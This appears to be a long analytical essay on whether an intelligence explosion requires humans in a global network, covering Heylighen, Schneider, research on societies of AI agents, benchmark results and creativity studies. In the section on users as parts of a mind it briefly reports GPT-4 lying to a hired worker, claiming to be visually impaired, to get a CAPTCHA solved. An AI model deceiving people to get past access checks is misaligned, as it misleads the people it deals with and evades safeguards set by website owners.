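The reply rebuts the claim that superhuman machines are impossible without people, but it is weaker against a practical version of Heylighen's claim. Chalmers's timetable spans centuries, while billions of people with working eyes and hands are already online. Heylighen could grant that a society of robots might one day do everything a Global Brain does and still expect the Global Brain to come first. But he would then be predicting which route is fastest, and could no longer say that the Global Brain is the only one.

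### Whether a closed system has to stop improving

The square root key shows that some processes settle down when you repeat them, but if you keep pressing the squaring key, any number above 1 grows without limit. Which key self-improvement more closely resembles depends on the returns to each round, so the calculator example doesn't establish whether self-improvement would level off.

The compiler is a better example because it does improve itself. But it applies the same rules every time, and a designer that becomes more intelligent might find new ones. Chalmers calls this "hill-leaping". A climber at the top of the nearest hill can't get any higher by walking uphill, but might land on the side of a higher hill by jumping. Chalmers has no proof that such jumps will always be available.

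One version of the second premise is strictly true. A closed computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so if it uses no randomness, it must eventually repeat itself. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion states, and no computer will last long enough to go through them all.

Even if a closed system does settle, it may settle at a very high level. AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any human player from the rules alone, because the rules of Go determine everything about the game. But a machine cannot work out by thinking alone what an unfamiliar bacterium does to a mouse, unless the answer follows from what it already knows. For subjects like that, Heylighen is right that the system needs input from outside.

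A small change to his example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose we multiply the number by some outside input at each step before taking the square root.

| Outside input at each step | What happens to the number |
|---|---|
| None | Settles at 1 |
| Always 100 | Settles at 100 |
| 100, then 200, then 400, doubling each time | Ends up doubling at every step too |

A steady supply of input raises the fixed point, while a growing supply removes it. This is only arithmetic, but it suggests that Heylighen's argument is strongest as a case for increasing contact with the world. It doesn't follow that this contact has to come through people, since the result would be the same whether the input came from a farmer's message, a camera or a laboratory instrument.

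### How well machines now learn from the world

Heylighen's description of an AI confined to its computer fitted much of the field in 2012, when a typical program received a photograph or a chess position and returned an answer. AI agents in 2026 act, check the result and try again. They work mostly in digital environments, but nearly everything involved in testing a new way to train AI is digital too. A training program needs chips and electricity, but it runs just as well if its author has no physical body.

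#### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can learn by acting in an unfamiliar environment. The system plays a series of turn-based games without instructions. It has to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what the goal is, then plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that AI systems struggled to solve them consistently without a lot of outside help.

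Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on its harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what it remembers from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes and carries forward only those it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose.

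| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness is the fair way to compare companies because every model gets the same one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement in one generation.

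The gap between the columns is at least as interesting for Heylighen's argument. Astra did better with no extra reasoning and a good memory than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. OpenAI had noticed something similar with Sol in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. TNW adds that a harness from Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. So a good part of the models' apparent inability to learn from experience was an inability to remember it, which ordinary software could fix. People had to write that software, but they didn't have to take part in the games.

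ARC Prize also counted actions to measure how much experience a player needs. For each level, the human standard was the median number of actions among the people who finished it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep distinguishing people from machines.

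In another setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened next. Heylighen thought a machine on its own would lack this kind of loop between acting and observing. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize doesn't treat these runs as a comparison with people.

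The games are still much simpler than the world. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games follow fixed rules towards definite goals. Each picture has at most 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours, or about 16,000 bits, and the player can take as long as it likes to respond. By a common estimate, a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits every second, and people often have little time to react, as when a cup falls. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that machines can learn by interacting, but it provides little evidence about the "high-bandwidth" part of the first premise.

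#### Spreadsheets and car parts

Results are more mixed on real work, which is messier. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. On a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, it answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Users could not rely on it for the other 37.5 per cent, even though the documents did not change and the task required no physical work.

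Robots have also begun to work outside laboratories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. This is impressive for one task in a place that engineers have arranged to be predictable, but it doesn't show that robots could do the work of a plumber, who has to repair unfamiliar sinks. And if a longer job took fifty steps, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, a robot that couldn't notice and correct its mistakes would finish the job only about 13 per cent of the time.

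Heylighen's description of machines therefore remains most accurate about physical skill. This supports his conclusion only if the explosion needs physical work, such as building new chip factories. Even then, hiring builders would not make their minds part of a network.

### Whose values the system needs

A self-improving system has to distinguish improvements from other changes. An animal can do this because it has needs, so an injury such as a burnt paw is bad for it. An AI system in training gets a score instead. Heylighen's argument holds only if such scores are not enough and people must supply the missing values.

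The system can become more intelligent even if the score doesn't express human values. Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for the number of descendants, which few people think is what makes life worthwhile. Human values matter enormously to whether an intelligence explosion would be good for people, but that doesn't show that they are needed for one to happen.

People still have to replace tests that have become too easy. A system that scores 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 can't use that test to find out whether its next version is better. ARC Prize is working on harder tests, including ways to measure open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Someone has to decide what those tests should reward, and a bad choice could send years of improvement in a useless direction. This need for human judgement is the best remaining support for Heylighen's point about values, though a few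 people writing tests are far from a Global Brain.

### How much people can tell the network

The fifth premise is that people supply what machines lack, but people pass on very little of their rich contact with the world. Someone typing 40 words a minute sends about four characters a second, or roughly 32 bits. An ordinary video stream carries several million bits a second. If intelligence requires high-bandwidth contact with the world, a cheap camera provides it much better than a person at a keyboard.

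Heylighen's defenders can answer that people send conclusions rather than raw signals. When a nurse types "he looks worse than yesterday", she draws on hours at the bedside and years of other patients. A camera in the room would record far more, but a machine might understand far less from the footage. This is a good answer, but it makes people valuable for their judgement rather than for the signals they supply, and only until a machine can make the same judgement from the pictures.

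The network may not need to include people. Chalmers imagined an AI surrounded by other AIs, and James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have since argued that intelligence grows through societies of minds. Thousands of AI agents that could use cameras and laboratory instruments and argue with one another would not be closed in the way the compiler is.

Part of Heylighen's argument is sound. Thinking alone cannot supply facts about the world, so a system needs a growing supply of them to keep improving across many subjects. In 2012 people were by far the best source, and they often still are for physical skills and for deciding what is worth improving. But his conclusion that superhuman intelligence can arise *only* with people in the network also assumes that machines will never get adequate senses, bodies and goals of their own. His concession about the longer term suggests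 that he didn't quite believe this.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Susan Schneider also thinks that people will become parts of a global brain, but for a different reason. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter, and eventually there are one or more "hyperintelligent" AIs.
2. At least one of them is a global brain system. It has an integrated presence across the worldwide internet, adapts as an economy does, and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
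3. People become "dynamical nodes" in this system by wiring into it.
4. If the first three premises hold, these wired-in people become part of a global brain.

She concludes that wired-in people become part of a global brain.

"Hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligent systems, which would beat people at everything, and what Schneider calls savants, which are far better than people at some things and oddly bad at others. A chatbot that can write ten pages in seconds but makes up some of the references is a savant, so she considers the first premise already true.

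A node is anything that feeds information into the system or does some of its computing. Schneider calls a camera that films a beach a "u-node", because information only flows out of it. A "d-node", or dynamical node, both sends and receives information. She counts someone scrolling through a social media feed as a d-node, because the software records which videos hold their attention and uses this to choose the next ones, and those videos affect what they believe and what they watch later. A phone is enough to make someone a d-node. Brain chips would do so too, but she thinks they may never spread beyond medicine.

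So she thinks the third premise is also true. She is unsure about the second, partly because governments may have secret systems that draw on public ones, but in January 2025 she expected it to come true within five to ten years.

#### People as a result of the network's growth

In Schneider's argument, AI gets smarter first and people become part of the system afterwards. Companies link their services because this makes money, and clever general-purpose AI helps to link them. People then join the network because it has become useful and hard to avoid. For example, anyone whose colleagues share documents through Google has to use Google too. In this account, people don't make the AI hyperintelligent by joining, except in the ordinary sense that it learned from their writing and feedback.

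Her definition of a global brain confirms this. She lists data centres, positioning systems, cameras, household devices and human users among its parts. She also distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one, which pursues its own goals. An autonomous global brain could lose all its human users and still meet the other conditions in her definition.

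Heylighen holds that there will be no superhuman intelligence without people in the network. Schneider's argument that people will end up in the network as AI advances doesn't support this claim, though both claims could be true. Her argument also isn't about an intelligence explosion, since a global brain that never designed a better successor would satisfy all four of her premises.

Schneider is also much less optimistic than earlier writers on the subject, among whom she names Heylighen and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. She doesn't claim that the whole internet will become one mind, or that a global brain would be conscious. When single cells join to form an animal, the animal can do more but each cell can do less, and she expects people in a global brain to lose some freedom similarly. They may not even know which systems they belong to, because one app can pass information to several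 networks with different owners. Competing AI services might also combine into larger systems that no company or government could control. These risks would be reasons to resist absorption into a global brain. Resisting makes sense only if absorption could happen, but that doesn't mean AI progress depends on it.

### When a user is part of a mind

Schneider's fourth premise is that anyone connected to a global brain is part of it. This follows almost automatically from her definition, which already counts human users among the parts, but it makes a person a part only in the sense that a beach camera is one. Human minds are ingredients of a superhuman intelligence only if they do some of its thinking.

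Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar question on a smaller scale, whether one person's mind can extend beyond the skull. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers (who later wrote about the singularity) proposed that it can. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is good, simply remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga had a belief about the address before she recalled it, then Otto had one before he looked it up, and the notebook is part of his mind. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, using it without hesitation and trusting what it says.

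Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that this reasoning confuses causing with constituting, since a tool may affect someone's thinking without being part of it. They parodied it with a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. A two-way connection doesn't solve the problem. A thermostat and a room affect each other continually, but this doesn't mean the room is measuring the temperature.

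Schneider reports two of the critics' reasons for rejecting cases like Otto's. One is that information from a notebook reaches the brain through the eyes and doesn't mix with the brain's other activity the way signals between brain regions do. The other is that a healthy person who leaves a laptop at home can still think. Defenders reply that Otto would be lost without his notebook, as many healthy people are without satellite navigation.

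Schneider doesn't try to settle the dispute, and her Global Brain Argument is meant to work whichever side is right. She feels that using a laptop isn't enough to extend a mind, but that a device built closely into the brain's own processes could extend one. She uses Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it with a chip. Schneider accepts that, on this view, most people with phones would be d-nodes without having extended minds.

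#### Turning the question round

The extended mind thesis is about whether a tool can be part of a person's mind. The Global Brain instead requires the user to be part of the network's mind, as the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto's.

One way to test whether something is part of a system is to remove it and see whether the system still works. Otto can't find the museum without his notebook, but Google Search would work just as well if you never used it again. If everyone stopped using it and stopped writing web pages, it would soon get worse. So perhaps the population is part of the system even though no single member is. But the test isn't decisive, because a brain still works well after losing one neuron, and neurons are certainly parts of brains.

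It is more useful to look at what people do in the network and what could do it instead.

| What the person does | Example | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as a sensor | A driver's phone reports that traffic has slowed | A roadside sensor |
| Uses the service | A student asks a question and reads the answer | Any other user, or an AI agent |
| Gives feedback | A reader rates one answer above another | An automatic check, where one exists |
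| Does a step of the thinking | A scientist sees that an odd result is worth following up | Nothing, until a machine can do it as well |

The first two rows barely require human minds. The driver's mind contributes almost nothing, since the phone would report the same thing from an empty moving car. The student is in a two-way loop with the system and counts as a d-node, but the system could answer the question without the student's help. Feedback matters more because it can improve the system, but a company can record and reuse it.

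Schneider mentions a small case that belongs in the last row. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, needed to get past a CAPTCHA, one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. It hired a person to solve the puzzle and told them that it was visually impaired. For a minute or two, a human mind did a necessary step in a machine's task, without an implant and without knowing what the task was. Software can now solve many of these puzzles without human help.

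## The claim that intelligence grows through societies, not single minds

Some writers conclude that intelligence belongs mainly to groups. For example, a scientist who spots an odd result worth following up has learned from teachers and books what a normal result looks like, and her finding becomes part of science only after others have checked it. If these writers are right, an intelligence explosion may need a society of minds, and that society may have to include people.

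### Three claims about societies of minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue against the idea of the singularity as one enormous mind that improves itself. All three work with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, and *Science* published the paper in March. It makes a claim about history, a prediction and a recommendation, and each needs its own support.

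According to the historical argument, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, while individual brains stayed much the same. Among primates, on this account, intelligence rose with group size and had little to do with how difficult the habitat was. Language then let people pass on what they knew, so nobody had to work everything out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept a grain store's accounts didn't understand what they did for the whole economy, and in this sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

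Evans and colleagues predict that the next leap in intelligence will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears", meaning humans. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, in mixed groups that keep forming and dissolving. One person might direct twenty agents in the morning and share a single agent with forty colleagues in the afternoon. They expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological. One trillion agents would mean 125 for every person.

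Evans and colleagues recommend putting as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. Companies now shape their models largely through human feedback, which the paper compares to a parent correcting a child. Evans and colleagues doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They want something more like courts and markets, where people and agents hold defined roles and check one another. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. Their statement in this part of the paper that "humans remain in the loop" describes how they think these institutions should work, although it sounds like a forecast.

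Primates are a poor example of the historical claim. The "social brain" hypothesis, which Evans and colleagues cite for it, holds that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, so individual brains did improve. Biologists also dispute the hypothesis. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted the size of primates' brains better than group size did. Writing is a much better example, because human brains have changed little in the 5,000 years since it appeared, while civilisation has changed greatly.

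Even if human intelligence has always grown through societies, the reason may be the limits of brains. Nobody can copy a human brain, run it faster or double its size, so joining brains together was the only quick way to get more thinking done. Developers can do all three with a machine, so the historical pattern may be weak evidence about intelligence in general.

Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" in an unusual sense. They mean that thinking moves into a larger social unit, whereas Good meant machines designing better machines. That is why they can write that the explosion "is already here", and they could be right even if no AI system ever designed a better one.

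### The debate inside a reasoning model

Their experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer.

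Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read the written reasoning and counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting to a different viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than an ordinary model built from the same base, and 21 points more likely to shift viewpoint. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. The comparison adjusts for the length of the reasoning, so the reasoning models didn't score higher just by writing more.

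To test whether these behaviours cause better answers, Kim, Lai and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1. They used a program that separates this activity into 32,768 features, each of which responds to some pattern in text. One feature responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32.

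| Change to the surprise feature | Share of 1,024 puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| None | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening a random conversational feature helped by only about four points more than strengthening a random unrelated one, so most of the gain was specific to surprise rather than to conversation in general.

In a second experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, by rewarding it for correct and properly formatted answers to Countdown puzzles. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent, and its working became more conversational, although they had not rewarded that. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with copies they had first trained on either dialogues between several characters or single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps, the copies trained on dialogues solved about 38 per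 cent of the puzzles, and those trained on single-voice solutions solved 28 per cent. With another small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and about 18 per cent. But the Qwen model without either kind of initial training eventually caught up with the copy trained on dialogues.

These experiments are good evidence that questioning its own work helps a small model with arithmetic puzzles, but much weaker evidence that a society is doing the reasoning. Gemini was instructed to count "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, though people write the same thing when they check their own sums. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results about six more times per problem and abandon failed approaches more often, which could be described more simply as getting better at noticing its mistakes.

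Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether Gemini can tell voices apart, and it estimated the number of speakers well in transcripts of real debates, even with the names removed. But those debates had several speakers, so the test can't show that a text written by one model contains more than one voice. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of the calculations behind its answer. The researchers take no side on whether the model simulates a group or a single mind arguing with itself.

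Evans and colleagues go further, writing that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. However, the direct interventions used much smaller models than DeepSeek-R1, and mostly simple puzzles. If the claim is right anyway, it makes people look less necessary, because one model produces every voice in the debate and no person has to take part, although people wrote the conversations it learned from.

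### Groups of agents against single agents

Developers also build actual groups of agents that exchange messages. These groups often beat a single agent, but five agents that debate for three rounds make fifteen model calls, while a single agent makes one. A fair test has to give the single agent similar resources, for example by letting it think for longer or answer the question several times and choose the most common answer.

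Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example from work by Choi and colleagues, averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a test:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Five agents debate | 71.5% |
| Five separate answers and a vote, with no debate | 74.7% |

The debate looks useful compared with the first row and harmful compared with the last. The five separate answers were the debaters' own opening answers, so the group would have done better if it had voted on those answers without debating.

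Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern when he reanalysed nine studies. In 474 comparisons with voting or with a single agent on a similar budget, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did no better in 74 per cent of cases. He warns that the studies aren't a random sample, since six were designed to test optimistic claims about groups.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether groups of agents outperform single agents. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares them on questions that require chaining several facts together. With equal amounts of written reasoning, single agents matched or beat groups in all three model families tested. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test. With similar amounts of computation, debate scored 1.3 points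 higher than voting, and a method in which models combine one another's drafts scored 2.7 points higher than voting.

The differences are much larger on tasks that take many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and group design, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

| Task | How the group worked | Score compared with a single agent |
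|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | A coordinator assigned and checked the work | 80.8% higher |
| Web browsing | Agents exchanged messages directly | 9.2% higher |
| Planning in a game | Every group design tested | 39% to 70% lower |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 80.8 per cent could mean going from 30 to 54 correct answers in a hundred. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts. In the planning game, each step depends on the earlier ones, so an agent that receives only a summary of them may lack the detail it needs. Each agent also has only part of the budget.

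Checking also matters. By one of Kim, Gu and colleagues' measures, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody checked their output, compared with 4.4 when there was a coordinator. They also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results. If it holds, though, the case for groups weakens as individual models improve.

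#### Why talking can make a group worse

The *PACE* paper includes a simple model of how agents influence one another. Let c be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round of discussion, and w the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If these chances stay fixed, the group's accuracy moves towards c/(c + w), wherever it starts. If c is 0.2 and w is 0.1, for example, accuracy moves towards 67 per cent. A group that starts at 50 per cent rises to 55 after one round. A group that starts at 80 falls to 76, because it has so many right agents that more of them become wrong than wrong agents become right.

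In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with a small Llama model, five agents all gave the same wrong answer to 16.4 per cent of questions after debating, compared with 2.4 per cent for five agents that did not communicate.

Agents can gain evidence from one another only if they have received different information. If they have all received the same information, discussion may still help by making them reason more, but a single agent could do that reasoning alone.

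Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing the evidence about four candidates among five agents. Each agent saw the facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but only a third of the facts that favoured the right one.

| Method | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| Vote without discussion, at a similar cost to the debate | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

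Discussion helped, but the group still did worse than if it had guessed. Every agent mentioned all its private evidence in only 6 per cent of cases. Giving one agent all the evidence worked far better and took about a thirtieth of the text. The model was weak by 2026 standards. A better one would probably share its evidence more reliably, but a single agent with all the evidence would still not need to share it.

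All these groups were small and worked briefly. Human science involves millions of people over generations, so the experiments don't refute the historical claim. They are relevant because machines allow a choice that human societies never had. Someone with a fixed number of chips can use them for one long line of thought, many separate attempts, or a conversation, and the conversation often works worst. Groups can divide a job and finish sooner, which would matter in an explosion that depends on short generations, but the groups that won in these tests consisted entirely of machines.

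### The older argument from civilisation

François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network software Keras and later designed the first ARC-AGI test, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence depends on a body, surroundings and a culture. A clever person raised alone in the jungle would achieve very little.
2. No single person could build an AI system more intelligent than a human. A whole civilisation will do it, with its books, computers and science.
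3. A single superhuman AI will therefore be no more able to build a better one than any of us is.
4. AI will instead join the process by which civilisation already improves itself, and that process makes steady progress without exploding.

In an interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet accepted that systems can improve themselves. He said this doesn't lead to an explosion because no system exists in isolation, so when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

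The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related case in his 2021 *New Yorker* article, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang examined the fear that programs would endlessly design better versions of themselves, and thought some of the alleged dangers of AI unwarranted. De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, quotes Chiang's view that recursive self-improvement takes place "at the level of human civilization as a whole". De Vries mostly agrees, but adds the qualification that computers won't make themselves smarter if "left to their own devices".

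Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Chollet almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His most important point for the social view is that if a hundred agents pursue a goal as coherently as one, it makes little practical difference whether we call them one individual or many. Chollet's third step compares one AI with one person, but an AI might do the work of a whole civilisation.

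One of Yudkowsky's examples was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook the whole culture of human Go by itself. Another was a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who planned their moves together online. Yudkowsky took the game to show that human brains combine badly, since they can exchange ideas only through slow speech and writing. The Kasparov example is weaker than it looks because he, like his opponents, had learned from chess culture, so the game didn't test how far a mind can get without a culture.

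Chollet also wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers who think a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky guessed that progress might speed up only fifty-fold, because experiments would still take time, but even that would be a substantial gain.

In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, including that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have had so much influence. But he pointed out that a simulated population of even average people would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. His argument keeps Chollet's social picture but replaces the biological people with simulated ones. Barak expected people to keep accelerating progress by building better tools, rather than through such a simulation.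 Another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, found some of Chollet's criticisms valuable but objected to his claim that exceptionally intelligent people don't achieve exceptional things, offering von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

Recent evidence partly supports Chollet. Anthropic's AI has been speeding up AI research mainly by assisting people, so it looks more like a new part of a human system than a machine improving itself alone. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is harder to reconcile with steady progress, although it covers only one company and a short period.

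### Why people would have to be members

Even if the social view is correct and no single mind, however large, can produce an intelligence explosion, a society of machines might. Evans and colleagues describe how one could work. An agent with a hard problem makes copies of itself, gives each copy a different part of the problem, and combines the results. A copy that gets stuck creates a smaller society of its own, and no step requires a person.

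To conclude that people must belong to the society, somebody has to add a premise about what people contribute. There are four main candidates.

| What people contribute | The premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Machines share blind spots that people don't have | What the system can do |
| Contact with the world | People know things that machines can't find out | What the system can do |
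| Goals | The system would have no direction without people | What the system can do |
| Goals | The system ought to serve people | What is desirable |
| Legitimacy | Machines shouldn't govern people without their consent | What is desirable |

#### Diversity

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members of a group have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of n members is as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent members, and adding more copies can't raise this above two. An equally accurate person whose errors were uncorrelated with the copies' errors would improve the average more than a million extra copies would, as long as the group gave that person's estimate enough weight.

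A different model might do the same job. In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined a Llama model with one from another company. The two models' right and wrong answers overlapped less than those of two copies of one model, yet voting improved by only 0.3 percentage points. To help, a new member has to be right when the others are wrong, not just different from them. Experiments on pooled creativity can test whether people have useful ideas that machines miss.

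#### Contact with the world

Heylighen included people because they have senses and bodies. The test with divided evidence supports part of this reasoning, since a member who knows something new can help. But giving all the evidence to one agent produced the best result. People who notice something new may therefore only need to report it, and could then leave the discussion to the machines.

#### Goals

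A system can improve itself by a score that doesn't express human values. Evans and colleagues' account of institutions makes it even harder to reserve the choice of goals for people. They write that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill its role, just as a court works because "judge" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever holds them. By that standard, a machine that chose good goals could take over the role of choosing them. People may still want to keep that role, since they have to live with the results.

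#### Legitimacy

A court of machines might reach more accurate verdicts than a human court and still have no right to send anyone to prison. This lack of authority would be a serious objection to the court, but it wouldn't make the machines less intelligent.

Legitimacy could affect what machines achieve, because people own the chips and the power stations and might switch off a system they hadn't agreed to. Chalmers would call this a defeater. The explosion would then depend on people's permission, which they can give or refuse without doing any of the system's thinking.

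Evans and colleagues argue that people should stay in these institutions mainly because power must check power, the principle behind the American constitution. This is a good reason to want people in the system, and it would matter even more if the machines could manage without them.

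## Whether pooling human and machine ideas produces more creativity

A network of machines would benefit from human members if people had useful ideas that the machines missed. Supporters of a merged network often call this contribution creativity and assume that pooling more minds produces more of it. Psychologists have tested that assumption on groups of people since the 1950s, and hundreds of experiments have now studied people working with AI.

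### How researchers measure creativity

Most researchers call an idea creative if it is both new and useful. Using a brick as a doorstop is useful but not new, and using one as a pillow is new but not useful. Grinding one up to make red paint is arguably both.

The result depends on who judges the ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared 28 studies in which the judges were experts, members of the public, the participants themselves, or software. Software can measure how unusual an idea is by comparing its wording with that of other ideas, but this is weak evidence of whether the idea would work. People can judge usefulness, though they often have to guess.

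Judgments of an idea made before anyone tries it can be badly wrong. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked experts to rate proposals for AI research, and the experts rated a language model's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers. The team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the proposals, and each spent more than 100 hours on the work. Once reviewers saw the results, scores fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

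Pooling ideas involves three steps, and each can fail separately.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Members come up with varied ideas | They wait for one another, or all think of the same thing |
| Combining | They build on one another's ideas | They copy an early idea and stop looking |
| Selecting | Someone picks the ideas worth pursuing | They choose a familiar idea over a better one |

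### Groups of people

#### Brainstorming

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. To test this fairly, researchers compare a group with the same number of people working apart, whose lists they combine, removing duplicates. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe did this with groups of four in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987) and found that people working apart produced about twice as many ideas as the groups did.

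Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why. The main cause was that only one person can talk at a time. The gap had little to do with people making less effort when nobody can tell whose idea is whose, or keeping quiet for fear of looking foolish. In the last experiment, people sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced less than half as many ideas as those who could ignore the lights.

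A computer network can remove this problem by letting everyone type at once, so nobody has to wait. In a 2007 review of such experiments, DeRosa, Smith and Hantula found that small online groups still produced fewer ideas than people working apart, but groups of more than about eight produced more.

More ideas are of little use to a group that can't recognise the good ones. In 2006, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe asked people to choose their best ideas after a brainstorming session. People who worked alone had produced more ideas, and more original ones, than interacting groups, but they chose no better, and neither did much better than random selection.

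#### How sharing guesses affects a crowd

The average of many independent guesses is often close to the truth because people's errors partly cancel out. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's guesses. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions on topics such as Swiss geography and crime. Each student guessed five times in a row and earned money for accuracy. Some saw nobody else's guesses, some saw the average, and some saw every guess.

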